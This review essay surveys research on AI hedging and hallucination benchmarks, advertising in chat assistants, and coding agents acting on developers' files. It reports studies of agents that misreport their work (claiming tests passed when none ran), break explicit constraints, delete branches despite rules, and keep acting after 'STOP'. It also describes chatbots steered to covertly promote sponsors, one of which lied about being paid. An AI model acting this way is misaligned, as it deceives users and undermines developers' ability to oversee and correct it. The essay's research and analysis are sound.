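In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on whether hedges change what people do. They asked 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Participants could use any source, and three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers took these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in 2023 and chose the questions so that half of the answers were wrong.

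One group saw the answers without hedges. For the other two groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me…") or in an impersonal form ("It's unclear, but it seems like…").

| Measure | No hedges (104 people) | First-person hedges (92) | Impersonal hedges (94) | No AI (114) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
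| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Wish to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Final answer was correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and confidence and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, which could be due to chance. The two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly from each other on these measures, but they did in how much people wanted to use the system. Neither kind changed how able, well-meaning or honest the system seemed to people.

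Accuracy improved even though the researchers placed the hedges at random, so that a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was right. Because half of the answers were wrong, any prompt to check was useful. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

The hedges also seem to have worked as a general reminder that the AI could be wrong. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the first-person group reached the correct answer 44% of the time, compared with 33% in the group that never saw hedges. This comparison comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is only suggestive.

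The experiment is good evidence that wording affects reliance, but weak evidence that random hedges would help with a better assistant. People without AI were the most accurate and were also faster than the group that saw unhedged answers, which would be unlikely if the assistant were usually right.

People also disagreed about what a hedge meant. Of the 186 participants who saw hedges, 102 thought the system could not settle the question. A few thought it was avoiding liability or trying to seem thoughtful. Someone who sees a hedge as a way to avoid liability may doubt the company's motives without becoming more careful about the answer.

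A small change in wording, such as from "pretty sure" to "quite sure", could apparently make people rely on a model much more, even if its answers are no more accurate. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues recorded how often people relied on answers in a simulated trivia task that used no real model output. People relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 92% with "I'm quite sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". These figures are rough, since all are multiples of four, which would fit about 25 judgements per phrase.

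### Wording that matches the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues tested whether people judge a model's answers more accurately when the wording reflects the model's internal confidence. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Some saw multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o.

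In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. They generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with discrimination scores averaging 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78, so it contained useful information about accuracy that did not reach the readers.

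The other 179 people saw explanations that varied in wording ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and length. Surer wording and longer explanations both raised their confidence. With GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, and a third version gave only the answer and the hedge. The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation.

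The researchers then kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "not sure" when confidence was low. For all three models, people's calibration and discrimination were better in this subset than with the ordinary explanations.

This improvement is partly built into the method. People believed the hedges, and the model's internal confidence predicted its accuracy, so matching the hedges to that confidence was bound to bring people's ratings closer to the truth. Participants also saw both matched and mismatched wording, so nobody used an assistant whose hedges were consistently informative. People who could learn that the hedges were accurate might respond more strongly to them.

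Matched wording improved participants' judgement but did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Most participants lacked the relevant expertise and chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right in 39% of those cases.

Participants in Kim and colleagues' study could search the web, which probably explains why even hedges added at random helped them. As with the decision aids that display a confidence figure, knowing an answer is doubtful improves a decision only if the person has a better source to consult.

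### Marks on words and claims

An interface can also show doubt without changing the assistant's sentences. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment on decisions made with a language model's help, compared uncertainty marks on individual tokens, on the relations an answer asserted (for example, that a drug treats a disease) and on the whole answer.

Uncertainty marks on tokens made people agree with the AI more but did not help them detect its errors. Marks on relations did not change agreement, but people who saw them clicked fewer links, searched the web less and reported relying more on the AI, including its uncertainty information. Marks on relations or on the whole answer also made people less confident in their own final answers.

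The drop in checking is the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found for first-person hedges. A vague "I'm not sure" gives people a reason to look elsewhere, whereas detailed marks may suggest that somebody has already checked the answer. Token marks can also mislead because, as Kim and colleagues point out, the probability of generating a piece of text is not the probability that it is true. A model may assign a low probability to a word because several other words would have done equally well, and highlighting it would draw attention to style rather than fact.

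Real conversations contain several such signals at once. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites studies in which access to sources could help people spot wrong answers, but citations could also raise trust even when they supported the answer poorly. One of Kim and colleagues' participants assumed an answer was right if the title of a linked page agreed with it. Researchers cannot easily tell from chat records how common this is, because the records contain what users typed next but not what they believed or did afterwards.

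### How often current models guess

The models in Kim's and Steyvers' experiments are now several generations old. People probably still respond to hedges much the same way, but newer models may differ in how often they answer when they should decline.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with a benchmark of factual questions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced the original set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version from October 2026, removes questions that had become too easy. It defines the hallucination rate as:

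incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The denominator excludes questions the model answered correctly, so the rate is how often the model gave a wrong answer when it did not give the right one.

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | 11% |
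| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | Maximum | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 59% |

The OpenAI figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the 11% figure comes from a Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Carbon并登顶Artificial Analysis智能指数，Alphabet三季度自由现金流为负* (2026). The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

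A hallucination rate of 59% means that, of the questions the model failed to answer correctly, it answered 59% wrongly and declined the rest. It does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are wrong. Suppose one model answers 80 questions out of 100 correctly and 12 incorrectly, and declines the other 8. Its hallucination rate is 12/20, or 60%. Another model answers 40 correctly and 6 incorrectly, and declines 54, so its rate is 6/60, or 10%. About 87% of the answers that each model gives are right (80 of 92, and 40 of 46), so a user who receives an answer has equal reason to believe either model.

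Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the benchmark, at 79%, but it still often guesses when it lacks the answer. Its net score, roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it must answer about 12% of all questions wrongly. That is more than half of the 21% it does not get right.

The rate also leaves out two distinctions that matter to users. It counts a lucky guess as a correct answer, and it doesn't separate hedged wrong answers from unhedged ones. It measures whether models decline to answer, but shows little about whether their wording is calibrated.

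The guessing rate can change greatly from one model to the next. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra. That result predates the harder set of questions, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% does not show that it guesses more than its predecessor. Drops as large as these two suggest that language models do not have to guess frequently.

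### When to answer, hedge or decline

Declining prevents a wrong answer from misleading anyone, but it also withholds answers that would have been right. A hedge keeps the answer available and leaves the checking to the user. Kim and colleagues' exploratory results allow a rough comparison, because they show how often people reached the correct answer in each situation:

| What people saw | When the AI's answer was right | When the AI's answer was wrong |
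|---|---|---|
| Answer without a hedge (first-person group) | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| Answer with a first-person hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| No AI answer | 77.9% | 64.7% |

Hedging loses 3.0 percentage points when the AI is right and gains 8.4 when it is wrong. If p is the chance that the AI is right, hedging helps when 8.4 × (1 − p) is greater than 3.0 × p, or when p is below about 74%. Giving no answer is better than hedging when p is below about 53%. On these figures, an assistant should hedge when p is between about 53% and 74%, decline to answer when it is lower, and answer plainly when it is higher.

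The exact thresholds deserve little weight because they rest on eight medical questions, and some of the underlying differences could be chance. The people who saw no AI answer also did not know there was an AI, whereas someone whose assistant has just declined to answer might give up instead of searching. Hedging in the middle range also has only a small benefit, less than two percentage points when the AI has a 60% chance of being right. Still, the calculation shows why a hedge that helped when a system was wrong half the time could do harm when a system is right 90% of the time.

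The thresholds also assume that the assistant can estimate p. Suppose it gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong. If it hedges all 100, the user has to check everything or ignore the hedges. If it hedges 15 answers, including 8 of the wrong ones, the user can find 8 errors with 15 checks. Fifteen hedges placed at random would lead the user to only one or two errors, and the other wrong answers would look safer because they weren't hedged.

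Frequent false alarms may also lead users to ignore warnings. Fighter pilots switched off ground warnings that sounded too often, and chat users can learn to skip an opening phrase that expresses doubt. Kim and colleagues could not observe this, because their participants saw only four hedged answers in a single session.

### The reward for sounding sure

Companies that want users to return may have a reason to avoid first-person hedges, even accurate ones, and to use impersonal hedges or none. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, first-person hedges improved people's accuracy but made them less willing to use the system. One participant called it "very non-committal". Impersonal hedges did not reduce this willingness, but they did not significantly improve accuracy either.

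This is only indirect evidence that people prefer confident answers. Participants did not choose between a confident assistant and a cautious one, and the hedges they saw were uninformative, so some of their reluctance was justified. People might value hedges more if they learned that hedged answers were wrong more often. But to learn this, they would have to find out which answers were wrong, and chat users often don't.

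If raters do prefer confident answers, training on their preferences will reward the model for sounding confident. Users want to know when to check an answer, but the training favours answers that please raters, who may not have checked them either. This creates a small goal conflict, which looks to the user like an ordinary error.

Test scores create a similar incentive. If a test counts only right answers, a guess can never lower the score, so a model should always guess. If a wrong answer loses k points and a right one earns 1, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds k / (1 + k). The benchmark's net score sets k at 1, so the chance must be above 50%. If k were 3, it would have to be above 75%.

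Artificial Analysis now counts both accuracy on factual questions and not guessing in its overall ranking of models. According to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, accuracy makes up 10% of the total and not guessing 5%. This seems to give developers some reason to make models decline to answer rather than guess. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's gains partly to fewer hallucinations.

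No single penalty for wrong answers suits every user. Someone settling a pub argument loses little from a wrong answer and may want the assistant's best guess even at 40% confidence. Someone asking about a drug dose might reasonably set the penalty k at 20, which would require confidence above 95%. An assistant could ask how much harm a mistake would do, or let users set the threshold themselves. Otherwise the developer chooses the threshold for them, and they can't tell from the answer what it is.

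## Chat assistants that carry advertising

A chat assistant that carries advertising serves both users, who want the best answer, and advertisers, who pay the provider for the users' attention. A more accurate model would guess less often but would not remove this conflict, which comes from how the provider funds the service. Providers can only disclose the advertising, keep it apart from the answer, or let users limit it.

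### Where the ads appear

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. By October it offered them in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that users of the Free and Go plans may see a labelled ad below a response, and that the more expensive plans have no ads. OpenAI promises that ads do not influence answers. It says that the ads run on separate systems, that advertisers cannot change or rank what ChatGPT writes, and that by default the model cannot see the ads.

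Google puts ads closer to the answer. In AI Mode, its conversational search, an ad marked "Sponsored" can appear in a list of recommendations. In another format, the Gemini model writes an ad tailored to the user's question. Google also shows ads in AI Overviews, the summaries on its search page. Google's *About ads and AI Overviews* explains that the company matches these ads to both the question and the overview, so someone who asks why a pool is green may see an ad for pool vacuum cleaners. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that Google is extending ads in AI Mode to ten more countries and, in the United States, to follow-up questions. Google also plans to bring ads to the Gemini app, according to *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app* (Adegbola, 2026).

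Microsoft's Copilot was already showing ads personalised from users' chat history in 2024, according to Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*.

MediaPost's *Google 'Sponsored' Ads Emerge In AI Mode* quotes Juozas Kaziukenas, an entrepreneur who asked for coffeemaker recommendations and got a sponsored listing in the middle of the others. He argues that an ad in that position influences how people read the whole answer.

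### What each feature can reveal

A label identifies the item that an advertiser paid for, but it can't show whether the payment affected the rest of the answer. Suppose an assistant lists four coffeemakers and labels the second as an advertisement. If the operator has instructed the assistant to favour that one, it can comply by mentioning, without a label, that the other three are noisy. This biases the answer even if every sentence in it is true.

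Separating the ad from the answer addresses this problem directly if the company does what it promises, but users can't check whether it does. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* points out that without access to the training data or fine-tuning, nobody outside can tell whether a company has tilted responses towards a product. Keeping the ad system separate also doesn't determine how the company trains the model. OpenAI says it optimises answers for helpfulness, and none of the evidence here contradicts that, but users would see the same screen if it were false.

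ChatGPT users can also open "About this ad" to learn why they are seeing an ad, but this does not explain why ChatGPT gave the answer it did. Switching off personalisation stops OpenAI from using past chats and ad history to select ads, though OpenAI still uses the current conversation. This protects privacy without reducing the company's interest in selling.

Free users can remove ads if they accept fewer messages and lose some tools. Researchers could use that option for a simple audit, sending the same questions from accounts with and without ads and comparing the answers. A consistent difference would suggest that advertising influences the answers, but identical answers wouldn't rule out a change the company had made to everyone's answers.

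A user can also change the answer by asking for it in another form. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) builds on a test by Wu and colleagues, in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when the operator's instructions gently favoured it. A 30-token request for a table defeated the steering. The strongest countermeasure cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. These tests show that models will follow instructions to favour a sponsor, but not whether providers give such instructions. Asking for a table helps only users who suspect steering.

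### Ads written into the answer

Researchers have mostly studied a more intrusive kind of advertising than OpenAI says it sells. Tang and colleagues built a chatbot that mentioned products in its replies, choosing them to suit the conversation and a profile of the user. They told 179 participants that the study was about the chatbot's personality and had them use it for writing and planning tasks, with no ads, unlabelled ads, or ads labelled with a "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of the reply.

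Between 67% and 88% of the people in each advertising group noticed products or brands, but many didn't recognise them as advertising. Some mistook the links for references, which made the chatbot seem better informed. With GPT-4o, the stronger of the two models, people rated replies with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than replies without ads. Labelling the ads lowered the ratings on every scale. Each group had only about 30 people, so the size of these differences is uncertain, but their direction is a problem for using trust ratings to judge a design, because the chatbot with a hidden commercial motive was rated highest.

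About half of the people who received the label did not notice it, and only three or four clicked on it (the paper gives both figures). About 18 participants asked the chatbot about its advertising or told it to stop. One asked whether it was being paid to advertise. The chatbot said no, and the participant later wrote, "It LIED to me." That false denial could do more damage than the ad, because it gives the user a reason to doubt the assistant's integrity.

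Advertising also appeared in the participants' own work. When one person asked for a cover letter, the chatbot added a sentence about making classroom materials with Canva, a design tool. An employer reading the letter would not see an advertising label placed beside the chatbot's reply.

### Persuasion with and without a label

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to pick a book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books on display as sponsored, so a person who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. One group used an ordinary search page, and the rest each talked to one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

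| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in detecting promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

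The accuracy figure is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

Placing sponsored books first in a chat did not significantly change the share of sponsored choices compared with the search page. This condition is the closest to a sponsored item on a list of recommendations, so the experiment gives little reason to think placement alone has a strong effect. Persuasion, however, raised the share by 34 percentage points over neutral descriptions, and the label and warning together removed only about 6 of those points.

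The 6-point difference was not statistically significant, but labels may still help. Based on the standard errors, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1. The researchers tested the labelled version a few weeks after the unlabelled one, with new participants, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable than one within a single experiment. They also asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere. This may have limited the labels' effect because, as with hedged answers, a reason for doubt helps most when people can check another source.

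The transcripts suggest another reason for the weak effect. The models praised sponsored books lavishly, but people were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model had added caveats to the other books or described them flatly. The labels were on the sponsored books, so they did not draw attention to how the models described the others. The labels also didn't change the models' behaviour, except that the models sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

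At the end, participants could swap their book for a dollar. About a third kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups, so the persuaded readers did not obviously end up with a book they wanted less. After the researchers explained the experiment and offered the swap again, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion groups, including the one that had seen labels throughout. Readers in that group seem to have learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

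This experiment is most relevant to Sponsored Agents, a format that OpenAI began testing in September. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes how a person who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. Unlike Salvi's participants, these users have chosen to talk to a seller, but the label serves the same purpose.

### Lower trust, unchanged influence

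Sunita Sah, George Loewenstein and Daylian Cain reported in 2013 that people who learned of a human adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but could feel more pressure to follow it. Refusing might suggest that they thought the adviser was corrupt, or deny the adviser a payment they now knew about. The pressure eased when people could decide in private or when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict.

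This pressure should be weaker in chat, because users decide in private and have less reason to worry about a machine's feelings. Neither Tang's nor Salvi's team measured it. But even if politeness plays no part, disclosure can lower trust in a chatbot without weakening its influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on an AI that flattered its users, with 2,610 people. A plain notice that they were dealing with an AI had no effect. Warnings about the flattery slightly reduced trust in the system's morality and competence (by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations) and made people less inclined to return, but did not change its influence on them.

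By contrast, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people discussed policy questions with a chatbot, and telling them beforehand that it intended to persuade them made it less persuasive. Perhaps people defend an opinion they already hold more readily than a preference among books they have never read. The wording may also matter, since a statement of intent describes the assistant, while "Sponsored" describes a product. But Salvi did warn people that the chatbot would promote some products, so wording can't be the whole explanation.

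### Does disclosure sustain trust?

Most of the evidence suggests that disclosing advertising does not help trust in the short run. Tang's participants rated labelled advertising below unlabelled advertising. Similarly, students trusted a partner's benevolence less after it admitted choosing speed over their safety. Disclosure might still preserve trust for longer if users would otherwise discover the advertising themselves. Some of Tang's participants felt angry and tricked when they noticed the disclosure. Nobody seems to have run a proper test, which would follow people for months and compare those who learned of the advertising at the start with those who found out later.

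Users can't see whether advertising has influenced an assistant's answer. If ChatGPT's answers really are independent of its ads, a user who trusts an answer less because an ad appears below it is undertrusting it. The same loss of trust is justified when an assistant steers its recommendations toward advertisers. A label that looks identical in both cases can't help users calibrate their trust in the answer.

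Users can trust an answer, the assistant and the company to different degrees. A user might distrust a recommendation for a sponsored coffeemaker, believe the rest of the answer and still dislike the company for selling the ad space. The book choices in Salvi's study mainly reflect trust in particular recommendations, while Tang's questionnaires measured trust in the assistant. Tang's chatbot had no brand, so the ratings could not measure trust in a familiar company. Users have to rely on that trust when a company promises independence, because they have no other way to know whether it keeps the promise.

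Developers of advertising systems often aim to make ads blend smoothly into the text. *AdSteer* (2026), a method for doing this in generated text, scored up to 83.5 on a benchmark's "trust" measure in one scenario. Earlier methods, whose insertions seemed forced, scored between 34.8 and 37.5. A smoother ad may be more pleasant to read, but it does not give the user any more reason to believe it.

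### Missing evidence from real use

OpenAI has data that could answer some of these questions. In March, about six weeks after the launch, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics", and in August OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) described its measures of trust as still strong. Neither page gives a figure, defines the measure or specifies whether it covers trust in the answers, in ChatGPT or in OpenAI. Steady trust could mean that users believe the promise that answers are independent of ads, that they barely notice the ads, or that those who minded have left or paid for an ad-free plan.

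Outside researchers have little data on how people respond to advertising in chat assistants. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) surveyed 48 people before ChatGPT had ads, and 31 called advertising in model responses unacceptable. However, opinions about a hypothetical product are a poor guide to what people do with a free one. *LLM-Auction* (2025) used simulated users because there were no large public records of how real users behaved when responses contained ads.

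Long studies are feasible. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment in which an assistant covertly argued for one side on universal basic income over eight weeks of use. The effect was small, so the large effect in Salvi's single session might not last, although a political opinion may be harder to change than a choice of book. A provider could run a similarly long study of advertising by withholding ads from a random group of free users for several months, then publishing both groups' trust ratings, how often they followed recommendations, and how many left.

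## Coding agents that act on a person's files

A coding agent acts by itself, whereas a bad answer from a chat assistant does no harm until somebody acts on it. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads the project's files, edits them, runs commands on the developer's computer and sometimes publishes the new code to a shared copy of the project. Older programming assistants only suggested code, which the developer could reject before it had any effect.

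Checking the finished code doesn't reveal everything an agent has done. A command can delete data, and opening a file can expose a password, without changing the code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, therefore treats an agent's code and its actions as separate things to check. The paper cites surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which the share of developers using agents rose from 31% in 2025 to 59% in a smaller follow-up in April 2026.

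### Enforced limits and written instructions

A developer can restrict an agent with software or with written instructions. With a software limit, a program compares each command with a list of forbidden commands before it runs and blocks any match, whatever the model has decided. A written instruction might ask the agent to show a list of files before deleting them. The model reads the instruction with the rest of the task but may not follow it, in which case nothing blocks the command.

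Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, argues that people merge instructions and enforced limits into a single boundary, along with what the interface displays and how the agent has behaved so far. Yan calls this boundary the "perceived control contract", which is whatever a person relies on when letting the agent continue without asking again. Someone who mistakes an instruction for an enforced limit will overtrust the agent, even if they judge its coding ability accurately.

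Yan reconstructed 30 episodes from public reports about Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini CLI. In each episode, the agent's actions or controls differed from what the user expected.

| What went wrong | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A control worked as built, but the user could not see what it covered | 17 | Safety rules loaded only when the agent opened files in one particular way |
| The user did not know that the agent or tool could do something | 5 | A sign-in email address ended up in the project's history |
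| The user relied on a written instruction as if software enforced it | 5 | The agent deleted thousands of current notes after a request to show old ones first |
| A control that the user understood correctly failed | 3 | Forbidden deletions went ahead |

One of the three failed controls was a set of rules a developer wrote to stop the agent from deleting branches, which are separate lines of work within a project. The tool listed 14 such rules as active, but the agent still deleted a branch twice. A contributor to the tool reproduced the fault and found that the software had loaded the rules but did not apply them to shell commands, the typed commands that operate a computer directly. The developer could restore the branch from a surviving remote copy.

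This developer had chosen an enforced limit and confirmed it was on, so trusting it was reasonable. Only a trial on a disposable branch would have exposed the fault.

The unread safety rules are an example of the more common problem. A user had put the rules in a subfolder, as the documentation allowed, and expected them to apply to all work in that folder. But the agent loaded them only when it opened a file with its dedicated reading tool. In automatic mode it tended to use shell commands instead, so it edited files there without loading the rules. One command inserted an invisible character that corrupted a file. The user noticed days later, after the file had reached the shared code and the backups, so restoring from a backup brought the corruption back.

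The rules had not loaded, though no component had malfunctioned in the usual sense. Even if the rules had loaded, the model could have ignored them, because they were written instructions. The user could not see either weakness.

Yan first requires designers to show, when a person delegates a task, which component enforces each limit, which actions the limit covers and what can switch it off. A note that the rules applied only to files opened with the reading tool would have warned the second user, but it would not have helped the first, whose screen already displayed the rules as active. For cases like the first user's, Yan proposes a visible record that a check ran when the agent acted.

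Hidden settings can also make an agent too restrictive. In three episodes, the software blocked actions that the user had clearly authorised. One user had granted full access and switched off approval requests, but a hidden setting overrode the visible setting and blocked deletions. Because approval requests were off, the user could not approve the deletions.

These counts don't measure how often agents fail or which product is safer. Yan worked alone, chose reports that described the events in detail, and had no one else check the coding. A script ranked 1,161 candidate reports, and Yan made decisions on 106 of them. The last batch still contained new kinds of fault, so the proportions might differ in a larger sample. The two examples above are stronger evidence than the totals because other people reproduced the faults.

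### Stopping an agent and recovering afterwards

None of the 30 reports describes a user noticing the problem before the action began. Nine users noticed during the action, five noticed afterwards but before it had further effects, and 16 noticed only after it had done damage. The sample probably overrepresents late discovery, since people have less reason to report a problem they caught in time.

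Stopping the agent often did not solve the problem. One user typed "STOP" when an agent began making edits nobody had requested. The agent stopped editing but ran a command to reverse its changes without checking for unsaved work that the command could destroy. In another case, the screen showed an error although the change had gone through, and retrying duplicated the work. Users' interventions fully contained the problem in six episodes, partly contained it in eight and failed in eight. Five users did not intervene, and three outcomes are unknown.

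The second requirement is therefore to show the result of stopping. An interface should show which actions finished and which were cancelled, and mark any retry so that it cannot make the same change twice. For a recurring task, it should show how many runs have occurred and when the next stop is due.

Recovery is also a problem because the conversation, the files and any outside system can each be in a different state. After two restarts, one user found that a recent conversation had disappeared and an old checkpoint had returned with a "Continue" button. The user did not press it because continuing might repeat work that had already had real effects. Yan's third requirement is that the interface identify which state a recovery restores. It should show what the agent will replay before offering to continue, and separate restoring the conversation from restoring the files.

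Yan offers all three requirements as ideas that still need testing. The reports contain a hint about trust. Users who described changing their habits stopped relying on the agent to follow a rule and turned to mechanisms they could inspect, such as an automatic check before every edit. Most reports end there, so they don't show whether trust in the agent recovered.

### How often developers correct their agents

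Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 projects. They used a language model to find moments when a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done, and identified 16,118 such episodes. They call all of these misalignment, although many were ordinary coding errors rather than conflicts of goals. An episode could take more than one of seven forms:

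| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% |
| Reported its own work inaccurately | 23% |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the fault | 12% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10% |
| Ran a faulty command | 3% |

In about 90% of the episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust. Another 8% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. The damage was limited partly because developers were watching. Few episodes were visibly resolved in the conversation, but in 91% of those that were, the agent corrected the problem only after the developer objected. Tang and colleagues doubt that this protection will last as people give agents longer tasks with less supervision.

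Between February 2025 and April 2026, the rate of misalignment fell by about 0.8 episodes per 100 developer messages each month. Over the same period, broken constraints and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of the episodes, but both could still have become less frequent. For example, if the rate fell from 16 episodes per 100 messages to 8 while the share involving broken constraints rose from 30% to 45%, broken constraints would fall from 4.8 to 3.6 per 100 messages.

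The evidence is also stronger for the increase in broken constraints than for the increase in inaccurate reports. The share of broken constraints rose significantly both in code-editor sessions and in command-line sessions, where developers tend to delegate broader tasks. The share of inaccurate reports rose significantly only when Tang and colleagues combined the two types of session. Command-line sessions contain more inaccurate reports (27% of episodes against 20%) and became more common over the period, so this shift could explain part of the increase.

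The method also counts only problems that developers noticed and mentioned, so the overall rate would fall if agents improved or if developers checked less. The data end in April 2026, before the release of the current leading models.

The changing mix still matters for trust because a developer may doubt an agent's integrity as well as its ability when it disobeys instructions or falsely reports that work is complete, even if the cause is just another error. Agents could therefore make fewer mistakes without earning much more trust. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more than obedience to a developer's constraints or honest reporting, because code is easier to test.

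### The agent's account of its own work

When an agent finishes, it usually writes a summary of what it did, and many developers read this instead of following every step. But the summary can be wrong, like a chat assistant's stated confidence, because the model that did the work also generates it. The model doesn't write the log of actions; the software around it records each action as it happens.

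*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' summaries with their logs in 5,851 sessions. The median session contained 59 actions, and the median summary made four claims. On average, a summary referred to about one action in eleven. Any readable summary of a long log has to leave out most of it, but a developer who reads only the summary learns little about how the agent reached its result.

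Some of the agents' claims had no support in the log. One agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had run none. Another reported that it had published its changes, although the log contained no publish command. In the first case, the code could still have been correct, but the developer would have had no evidence that it was.

The study can't establish how common such claims are. The researchers used a language model to judge whether the log supported each claim, then checked 99 of its judgements by hand. The model accepted 67% of these claims, while the human reader accepted only 36%. The researchers chose the 99 claims to cover different verdicts, so neither figure applies to summaries in general. The disagreement suggests that a developer who asks a second model to check the first one's summary might get too lenient a verdict.

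Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also report that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its summary resembled the plan rather than the log. Part of this result follows from how they measured resemblance. They reduced the plan, log and summary to sequences of action types, such as reading and writing, and compared the longest sequences these had in common. If the log contains every planned step in order, anything the summary shares with the plan also appears in the log, so the summary cannot be closer to the plan than to the log. Only sessions that departed from the plan could therefore show the effect, which makes the result weak evidence that agents disguise a change of plan.

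Their advice to designers does not depend on that result. An interface could link each claimed action to its entry in the log, and mark any claimed outcome, such as a fixed bug, that has no check in the log. The developer would then examine about four claims instead of 59 actions. Developers seem to need this kind of help. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% said that agents often reported finishing work when parts were missing or broken, but only 20% logged or audited agents' actions.

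A fuller summary could also acknowledge the agent's failures, since acknowledging mistakes helped robots keep some trust. But an agent can acknowledge only the failures it has detected, so people still need the log to find the rest.

### What people approve, and what they see when they do

Many agents ask for approval before a risky action so that the person can prevent damage, but people often approve without reading the request. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of 16 people who used agents, only three read the requests carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed the command but not what it would do to the files.

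Developers who review an agent's code carefully are not much more careful about approving its actions. Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven types of action, such as accessing the internet or running destructive commands, and 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to review requests less closely, and did not compensate with other safeguards.

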